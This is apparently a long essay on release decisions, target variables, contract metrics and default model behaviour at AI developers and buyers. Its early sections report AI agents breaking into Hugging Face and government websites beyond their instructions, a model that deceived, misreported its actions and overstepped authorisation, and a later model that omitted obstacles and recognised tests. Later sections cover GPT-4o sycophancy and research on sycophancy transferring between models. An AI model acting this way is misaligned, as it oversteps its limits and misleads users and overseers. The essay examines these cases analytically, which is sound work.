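On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company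 had also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It also notes that the company released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before its shares began trading. Both points are reasonable, although the post accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company had told investors about the delay in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

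The announcement doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7% but adds that index funds had to buy the stock that day. If investors reward caution, $g$ is smaller than developers assume, but one day's trading is weak evidence that they do.

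### What stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI paused training twice and gave up a planned release. The first pause came after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped certain advanced training for two weeks and held back some larger runs until the end of August. In September OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites. It resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some training for several weeks after incidents with its own models.

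Real break-ins caused these pauses, and no company could treat a break-in as a non-blocking test result. OpenAI then turned the July incident into a test. It took the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and added "honeypots", tempting targets that a model can attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI can now use this test to find the same fault in later models before they attack anyone outside the company.

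GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, failed in testing. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

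The fault came with an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become less "lazy", meaning that it gave up on tasks less often. An agent that pushes through obstacles will finish more tasks, but some of those obstacles are deliberate limits. A developer that measured only completed tasks would have counted GPT-6.1 Astra as progress.

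Several things probably helped these tests stop the launch. An agent can overstep its permissions within a single task, so OpenAI could measure the fault within days and compare the result with the previous model's. After April 2025, the company had also committed to treating deception as grounds for stopping a launch. The July break-in had shown what could happen when agents ignore limits. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, also notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI could also wait more easily because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month. Still, it gave up the launch on the eve of its own developer conference, which suggests that a deadline doesn't always outweigh test results.

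Few of these conditions hold for a model that makes people lonelier. The harm takes months to measure, there is no single event like a break-in for the news to report, and the company may have no earlier result for comparison.

OpenAI's release standard is also hard to judge from outside. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, stated that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons Jain had given for holding back GPT-6.1. The new model may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, and a small decline may be acceptable given other gains. But without a published threshold, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company applied the same standard to both models. GPT-6.2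 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring.

OpenAI told Axios that it has adopted safety requirements that may delay releases, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said some of the companies' unreleased models may never reach the public.

### The case for releasing early

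Testers can't foresee everything that millions of people will do with a chatbot. Microsoft launched a chatbot for its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced a rival. Within days, users reported that it had insulted them, and it told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him. Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could make the model stray from its intended tone, and that the company had not fully expected people to chat with a search engine for entertainment. It argued that the only way to improve such a product was to have people use it. It soon limited conversations to five questions.

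The argument is strongest for rare faults. If a fault appears in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have a 9.5% chance of seeing it. A product with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 cases on the first day. In a December 2026 article, summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI said that fixed tests cover only known risks and selected situations, and that capable models may recognise the tests. The company therefore combines them with observation of real use and with AI agents that search for faults.

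Delay can also do harm. If OpenAI's honeypot results are right, GPT-5.6 Sol is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to attack things it shouldn't, and people kept using Sol each week that OpenAI held Astra back. Delay also makes people wait for the benefits of a better model.

None of this requires releasing a model to everyone at once. If the company in the example gave the new model to 1% of its users, it could expect about ten cases of the fault on the first day, which is enough to find it. A limited release works for faults that somebody will notice quickly and that the company can undo. It's a poor way to learn whether a model will help someone attack a hospital's computers, since withdrawing the model afterwards doesn't repair them. A developer that lets people download its model can't withdraw it.

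Slow harms need a different arrangement, because once every user has the new model, the company has no comparison group. In the launch calendar above, the company could launch on 22 September but keep a randomly chosen tenth of its users on the old model until November. It could then compare the two groups in its survey of sleep and loneliness without delaying the launch. Before launching, it would need to decide how bad the results must be for it to withdraw the new model.

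## Vendors, buyers and the measures written into contracts

An organisation that buys or commissions an AI system usually starts with an aim too vague to give a computer, such as finding good customers or helping the sickest patients. Somebody has to turn that aim into a target variable, the measurable quantity the system learns to predict. Researchers call this step problem formulation. The available data often influence the choice of target variable as much as the original aim does.

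### From an aim to a target variable

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a project that one of them observed while working as a data scientist at an American e-commerce company in 2017. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car and sold those details to dealers as leads. Its project manager asked the data scientists to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

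Staff had different ideas of what made a good lead. Some looked at the applicant's salary, and others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the particular dealer would finance. To predict that, the data scientists needed records of dealers' past decisions, but few dealers shared them and CarCorp gave them little reason to. The team turned to credit scores instead. It had scores for only about 10% of applicants, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved an applicant's chances, so the task became predicting who scored above 500.

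Even this simpler task proved too hard. Many applicants scored between 476 and 525, a range that spans the line, and the model separated them little better than chance. The team considered buying more data from a credit bureau but couldn't tell whether the data would help without buying them. The company halted the project two months later.

Matching applicants to dealers would have given almost everyone a chance of reaching some dealer, whereas the credit-score target would have excluded everyone below 500, including people whom dealers might have financed. But matching would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, and the credit-score target might have introduced dealers to applicants they used to ignore. Passi and Barocas don't think either choice is obviously fairer. They report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice, and that business requirements,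 cost and the available data shaped it far more than anyone's moral views. This was one project at one company, though the researchers saw similar patterns in several of the company's other projects.

### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

CarCorp never used its model, but American hospitals used one with a similar fault for years. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

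The study used records from one large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

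The algorithm didn't use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients scoring in the top 5%, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The problem was using cost as the target. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients'. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated the needs of patients who received too little care.

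To measure the gap, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally sick. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, each with a different target. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile.

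| Target variable | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions rather than total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group also accounted for less of the hospital's future spending, which matters to a buyer who runs the programme to save money. All three algorithms predicted each outcome reasonably well, so a hospital that tested only general accuracy would have had little warning about the choice.

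Doctors corrected only a small part of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to put the improvements into a future version. The paper describes the position in 2019 and doesn't cover what hospitals later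 received.

The manufacturer had understandable reasons for choosing cost. Insurance claims record it accurately, health has no single measure, and part of the programme's purpose was to reduce spending. Independent experts at the Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A hospital could learn from that comparison which product predicted cost best, but not whether cost was the right thing to predict.

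### A sepsis alarm that worked differently in each hospital

Hospitals also buy systems that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers in Michigan published an outside test. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a later review, reports that across 38,455 hospital stays the model identified 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

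Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's own tests at three sites had produced values from 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies of the model and reported an AUROC of 0.65.

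The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on these orders may flag infections they already suspect. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this reliance among the likely reasons for the poor results, along with outcome labels that weren't based on clinical criteria.

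Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. It did better than the first version at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alarm to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that triggers the alarm | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts to check per case in the next 12 hours |
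|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's trigger of 35, its alarm would have missed more than 40% of cases. MetroHealth also had the highest AUROC, yet a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon. That share depends on how common the condition is:

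$$\text{share with sepsis} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

Here $s$ is the share of sepsis cases that the alarm catches, $c$ is the share of patients without sepsis that it does not flag, and $\pi$ is the share of all patients who develop sepsis. At MetroHealth, $s$ was 60%, $c$ was 96% and $\pi$ was 1.8%, which gives about 20%. In Oregon the alarm wrongly flagged three times the share of patients without sepsis (12% against 4%), but sepsis was more than three times as common.

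The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises that the model's scores are unreliable until then. This removed 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so an alarm that catches 60% of the rest gives advance warning of only 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that a warning would have added little, but a buyer should know about them before relying on the 60% figure.

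According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The study didn't measure whether the second version saved lives.

### Paying for each resolved conversation

A hospital can check its records to find out who developed sepsis, but a company that buys a customer-service agent may never learn whether a customer's problem was solved. Doubtful cases may still count as successes under its contract. Intercom, for example, charges $0.99 for each resolution by its Fin agent, and has included cases where the customer leaves without asking for more help.

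Vendors have a fair reason to count a customer's silence as success. Most people don't thank an AI system after it tells them how to reset a password. If only explicit thanks counted, vendors would go unpaid for much of their good work or have to pester customers for confirmation.

Suppose that an agent handles 1,000 conversations in a month. The vendor bills 500 as resolved and staff take over the other 500. But 100 of the 500 customers in the billed conversations had given up. The billed resolution rate is 50%, while the true rate is 40%. If $p$ is the price per resolution and $g$ is the share of billed customers who gave up, the buyer pays

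$$\frac{p}{1-g}$$

for each problem that the agent solves. At $0.99 and 20%, that comes to about $1.24.

The buyer may also have little reason to look for these customers. In this invented example, assume that staff time costs the company $6 per conversation. If the agent had passed the 100 frustrated customers to staff, the company would have spent $600 on staff time and saved $99 in fees, for a net increase of $501. Some of the 100 may contact the company again and others may take their business elsewhere, but the monthly report on the agent may show neither. Both the vendor and the buyer can therefore be satisfied with a measure that counts customers who give up as successes.

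The main alternative is to pay per seat, with one licence for each employee who uses the software. The next table shows how the vendor's monthly income would change under three contracts if the agent kept another 50 conversations away from staff.

| Contract (invented prices) | The 50 customers get their problems solved | The 50 customers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price per seat | No change | No change |
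| $0.99 per resolution, with silence counted | +$49.50 | +$49.50 |
| $1.24 per problem that a later check confirms as solved | +$62 | No change |

Paying per resolution has an advantage over paying per seat because the vendor shares the risk of a bad product. A vendor that sells seats earns the same whether its agent works well or sits unused, so the buyer carries all of that risk. The vendor may even earn less if the agent works so well that the buyer needs fewer employees and therefore fewer licences. Under a resolution contract, the vendor loses income whenever its agent hands a customer to staff, so it has a reason to find out why. The arrangement works best for simple requests where failure is obvious, because a customer whose password still doesn't work will probably come back and say so.

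The vendor's resolution rate can't show whether this advantage outweighs the reward for discouraging customers, because the contract defines what counts as a resolution. An independent test would compare similar companies under the two kinds of contract, using a measure the vendor doesn't control, such as how many customers contact the company again about the same problem within a week.

### Employers' targets for output

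Some employers set similar targets for their own staff. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product.

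The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, adjusting for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew with further use.

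The evidence suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and changes that added features or fixed bugs increased faster than the total. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The size of the gain is less certain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compared each adopter only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted estimated average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

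The company's pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, and reviewers couldn't keep up. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

For every 100 changes merged before, about 310 were merged later. Based on these percentages, the number that a person had looked at rose from 89 to about 211, while the number that nobody had looked at rose from 11 to about 99. A count of merged changes does not distinguish between the two groups.

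This doesn't prove that the code got worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues warn that these checks miss defects that appear later and code that becomes harder to maintain. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company gave its engineers unlimited use of AI tools and had many newer projects, where the gains were largest, so most employers should expect smaller gains.

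*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a less clear pattern in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for much of it.

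Even well-reviewed code may be of little use to anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, compared coding activity with software releases and downloads. AI raised activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure too, since a repair to an existing program may help its users without attracting new ones. But an employer that counted only activity would have reported a much larger gain than one that counted releases.

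He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. Otherwise, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of incentives, a strong reward for measured work can draw effort away from unmeasured work.

### What buyers can demand

A buyer can start by asking what the model's target variable is. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question that any hospital manager could then put to a vendor, about whether that variable is a suitable proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. To check the answer, *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests testing whether the target also predicts related outcomes. The test has to compare groups of people as well as look at the total, because in the hospital case cost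 predicted illness fairly well overall, and the fault appeared only when the researchers compared Black and White patients with equal scores.

Managers may not realise that they should ask how a model's target was defined. *FairTargetSim* (2024) observes that technical staff often take the target as given, while managers don't understand what it implies. The paper presents a simulator in which users define two versions of a good employee from real psychometric test data and see how the resulting models differ in fairness and performance. The simulator could help a manager who has never built a model see that the choice of target isn't purely technical.

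The next safeguard is local validation, in which the buyer tests the product on its own cases. A hospital can run a sepsis model silently for a few months, compare its scores with what happened to patients, and only then switch on the alarms. This is easier before the purchase. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of Epic's model silently at the same time, but the hospitals already depended on the alarms for patient care.

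Small buyers will find this difficult. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year and a 3.5% sepsis rate would see only 35 cases. If the alarm caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. Several small hospitals could pool their results, as the four health systems did without sharing any patient records. They would still need to look for differences between sites, because an average would have hidden how much worse Michigan's alarm performed than MetroHealth's.

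A buyer can also insist on an audit of outcomes after the system goes live. For a sepsis alarm, the most important outcome is whether fewer patients die. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a five-hospital study of TREWS, a different sepsis warning system. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. Staff responses weren't randomized, so those patients may still have differed in other ways, but mortality is much closer to the hospital's real aim than a count of correct alerts.

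The buyer of a customer-service agent could survey customers from a random sample of billed conversations and adjust the invoice based on the results. With a sample of 100, the estimated share of customers who had given up would usually be within about 8 percentage points of the true share, if most of those surveyed replied. Customers who gave up may also ignore the survey, so the buyer should check repeat contacts and cancelled accounts too. The contract needs to give the buyer access to the conversation records and the right to show them to an independent auditor.

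Buyers often have more of the evidence needed to find faults than they realise. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the hospital algorithm without contacting its manufacturer, because the hospital had the scores, the insurance claims and the medical records. The manufacturer confirmed the fault only after the researchers pointed it out.

The people a system will affect could also help to choose the target. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* argues that developers need knowledge of communities and health inequalities to avoid reinforcing biases in their data. Patients might have told the hospital that they had missed appointments because they couldn't get time off work or had no way to travel, which would have given a manager reason to doubt that low spending meant good health. Consultation takes time and patients will disagree, but they can influence the target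 only if the hospital asks them before it signs the contract.

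## How a chosen default persists

A hospital that finds a better target for its algorithm can write it into the next contract, but a criterion is harder to replace in a product that millions of people use every day. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but went back to a version that Altman also described as sycophantic. Some customers could still choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February 2026, and its tone influenced the models that replaced it.

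### Settings that people leave alone

Researchers measure the effect of a default by giving groups of people different starting options and comparing what they end up with. Across 58 such studies with 73,675 participants, the average effect was $d = 0.68$, or about two thirds of a standard deviation. If half of people would otherwise choose an option, an effect of that size would raise the share to roughly three quarters. Results varied widely, and in two studies people were less likely to end up with an option when it was the default.

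The true average is probably lower, because journals prefer to publish striking results. Most of the recent argument about this concerns nudges, a wider group of techniques that includes defaults, reminders and labels. One review put the average effect of nudges at 0.43. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes two reanalyses that corrected for publication bias and found averages near zero, one of them 0.04. It criticises both for presenting the average as the main finding. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, also objects to averaging over such different interventions. A reminder to pay a tax bill may have almost no effect while automatic enrolment in a pension has a large one, so the corrected average for all nudges isn't an estimate for defaults.

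Publication bias can still be large. Nudges reported in academic journals raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials covering more than 23 million people. The 0.68 figure for defaults is therefore probably optimistic.

The 58 studies also predate ChatGPT. People may be even less likely to change a chatbot's default behaviour, because a pension form has a box to untick, while a ChatGPT user may never learn that another version would have disagreed with them. Telling people about a default probably doesn't cancel its effect. In a pooled analysis of 117 results, most of them about defaults, people were more likely to go along with a nudge when the researchers disclosed it, though nearly all the studies were done online or in a laboratory.

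### Old tests and new versions

Developers often check that a new version does at least as well as the old one on existing tests, a practice called regression testing. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$s_i(\text{new}) \ge s_i(\text{old}) - \epsilon_i \quad \text{for every test } i$$

where $s_i$ is the score on test $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is the largest drop the developer will accept. Some tolerance is necessary. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of showing a false drop, an equally good model will fail at least one of them 64% of the time.

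Such checks protect users from losing something that worked. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model after less than a week, because automatic monitoring had detected more flagged content. But a fault that nobody has measured before has no old score to compare with, so it can't block a release the way a worse score on an existing test can. The next table gives an invented example.

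| Version (invented scores) | Mathematics score | Answers that flatter the user |
|---|---|---|
| January | 70 | 10% |
| March | 78 | 25% |
| April | 80 | 45% |

Users complain about the April version. Going back to January would lower the mathematics score by ten points, and going back to March would lower it by only two, so the developer picks March. It then adds a test for flattery and uses the current version as the baseline, so a model that flatters users in 25% of answers passes. To get back to 10%, somebody has to set a standard that the current model fails.

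OpenAI doesn't mention a formal rule of this kind in its account of its release process, but its decision in April 2025 to restore the 27 March version of GPT-4o followed similar reasoning. In its log, OpenAI credits the March update with cleaner code, better problem-solving and making the model feel "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". The previous GPT-4o update in the log dates from 29 January. Because the technical gains and the tone came in one model, OpenAI couldn't return to January's tone without losing the technical gains made in March.

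OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior", which was presumably true compared with the version it had just withdrawn. The log lists only one further change to GPT-4o, concerning how it used its image tool, before GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August. If the log is complete, the March version remained the default for another 100 days.

Business customers also have reasons to keep old behaviour. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires most of the models it sells to other developers, so that they can test their software with the replacement. A developer who has built a product around the old model's behaviour will tend to treat any change in it as a fault.

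### What one model passes to another

Developers also use existing models to write training examples for new ones. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a new model can pick up sycophancy this way. They studied OLMo 3 7B, a small model whose developers publish its training data. At one stage of its training, the model sees pairs of answers to the same prompt and learns to prefer one of them. In nearly half the pairs, the preferred answer came from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen model. OLMo is meant to learn from the difference in quality.

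The researchers chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook disagreed. The researchers counted how often the model abandoned its correct answer and averaged the results over 11 different objections.

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Correct answers abandoned |
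|---|---|
| Before training on preferences | 12% |
| After training on all the preference data | 32% |
| After training on the Qwen pairs only | 35% |
| Qwen pairs only, with preferred and rejected answers swapped | 0.6% |

The training data contained almost nothing that looked like this behaviour. In only 11 examples did a user correct a fact, and in none of them did the model wrongly give in. Blank and colleagues explain the result by what this kind of training rewards. When one teacher writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the data is

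$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected teachers would give answer $y$. Training therefore reinforces whatever the preferred teacher does more often than the other, including habits that the developer never considered. The larger Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Across students trained with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of this ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy.

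The researchers filtered out up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples, with little effect. Drawing answers from a pool of 23 models led to a smaller increase in sycophancy, probably because no single teacher's habits dominated. The student models in these experiments were small, and the test covered only factual questions, so the result may not hold for large commercial models.

Other experiments suggest that models can pass on preferences through text that seems unrelated to them. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed a model to love a particular animal and then had it paraphrase ordinary sentences. Training another model on these paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the effect appeared even when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is.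 *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes such results to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters.

Reward models also inherit preferences from the models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Earlier work had two of them, trained by the same developer on the same human preferences, score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across the ten models, the difference was medium-sized ($d$ between 0.40 and 0.43). A developer can therefore replace all its raters and still keep some of the leanings of a base model it chose for other reasons.

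Using a model as the judge can also preserve its preferences. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that model judges favour student models trained on data from models related to the judges. None of these experiments tested whether GPT-4o's habits carried over to OpenAI's later models.

### The protest over GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original. That gave people time to build habits around it. The table lists the main dates in its history, from OpenAI's records and Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

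| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | Released GPT-4o |
| 29 April 2025 | Announced its return to the March version |
| 7 August 2025 | Made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o, then restored it within days for paying subscribers |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | Removed it from ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | Stopped selling developers access to the continually updated ChatGPT version |
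| 3 April 2026 | End date for customised chatbots belonging to business and education customers |
| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for the original May 2024 version sold to developers |

GPT-5 validated users less, and some protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user called the model a partner in a creative business and said losing it without notice was a heavy blow. Many also objected to having no choice, and Lai argues that this turned individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights.

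The final retirement drew a larger reaction. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and activity peaked around the February removal. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, 2% were mainly about alternatives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people tried to recreate the model themselves.

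These posts can't show how most users felt. Lai's came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, while hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. Wu, an independent researcher, also relied on a language model to classify the posts. But OpenAI didn't need a representative sample to see that some paying customers might leave.

The protest affected later models as well as the retirement date. OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and new controls for warmth. OpenAI retired GPT-4o once it considered these improvements to be in place. The new models therefore had to satisfy people who had grown used to the old one. Some of those people had good reasons to prefer it, such as a working method they had spent months refining. Others may have wanted back the flattery that OpenAI was trying to remove, and a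 request for more warmth could come from either group.

OpenAI also justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure partly reflects OpenAI's own default, because everyone got a newer model automatically and GPT-4o had come back only for paying subscribers, who had to select it. If the figure refers to all of ChatGPT's daily users, it still represents a few hundred thousand people.

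### When staff adopt the measure as their aim

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when people with rich and subtle values adopt a simplified version of them, usually a number, and let it guide their decisions. Someone might buy a fitness tracker to get healthier and end up caring mainly about the step count. Goodhart's law describes a gap between a measure and what people want. In value capture, people's wants move towards the measure, so they may stop noticing the gap.

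OpenAI's history fits this description in part. In 2023 some staff questioned whether to count visits, but by October 2025 managers treated disappointing usage as an emergency. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had meanwhile hired rapidly, taking many of its new staff from technology giants that try to keep users on their screens. People who joined after 2023 found the measure already in place and had no part in the argument over adopting it.

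The justification for counting users changed too. OpenAI had defended return visits as a sign of usefulness, but when it later made revenue its main business measure, its president called the number of weekly users a proxy for revenue.

Still, messages and targets are evidence of what a company rewards, but employees may privately value other things. After Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a talk in June 2025 about protecting vulnerable users, colleagues sought him out to say how much the work mattered. Some described difficult experiences of relatives or friends. Value capture is therefore at most a partial explanation, because people can keep their wider values and still work towards the target their managers check.

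### Personality settings as a remedy

After the April rollback, OpenAI wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised a choice of default personalities. Customers can now select a style such as "friendly" and adjust the model's warmth, enthusiasm and use of emojis.

The remark is true of tone. A grieving widow and a programmer in a hurry may reasonably want different replies, and a setting lets each decide without affecting the other. It is a less convincing explanation of what went wrong in April, because flattery can mislead users whichever style they choose.

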